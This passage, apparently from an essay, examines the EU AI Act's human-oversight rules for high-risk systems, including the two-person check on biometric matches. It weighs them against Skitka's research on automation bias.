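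The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 with many of its requirements taking effect later, deals with oversight more directly. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

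The provision on awareness has some experimental support. In Skitka's flight simulation, training about typical errors was the only measure that reduced how often participants followed wrong advice. Authority also matters, because officials who can spot errors but can't easily overrule the system will correct fewer of them. But the Act does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so an organisation could provide the training and authority without knowing whether its staff notice any errors.

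For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka's pairs of students made as many errors as students who worked alone, but they shared one screen and one task. Two people who judge a match separately may do better, as long as neither knows what the other decided. A close look-alike could still fool them both, since they would be comparing the same two faces. The Act lets EU or national law waive the two-person check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, so the people with the most to lose from a false match may not get it.
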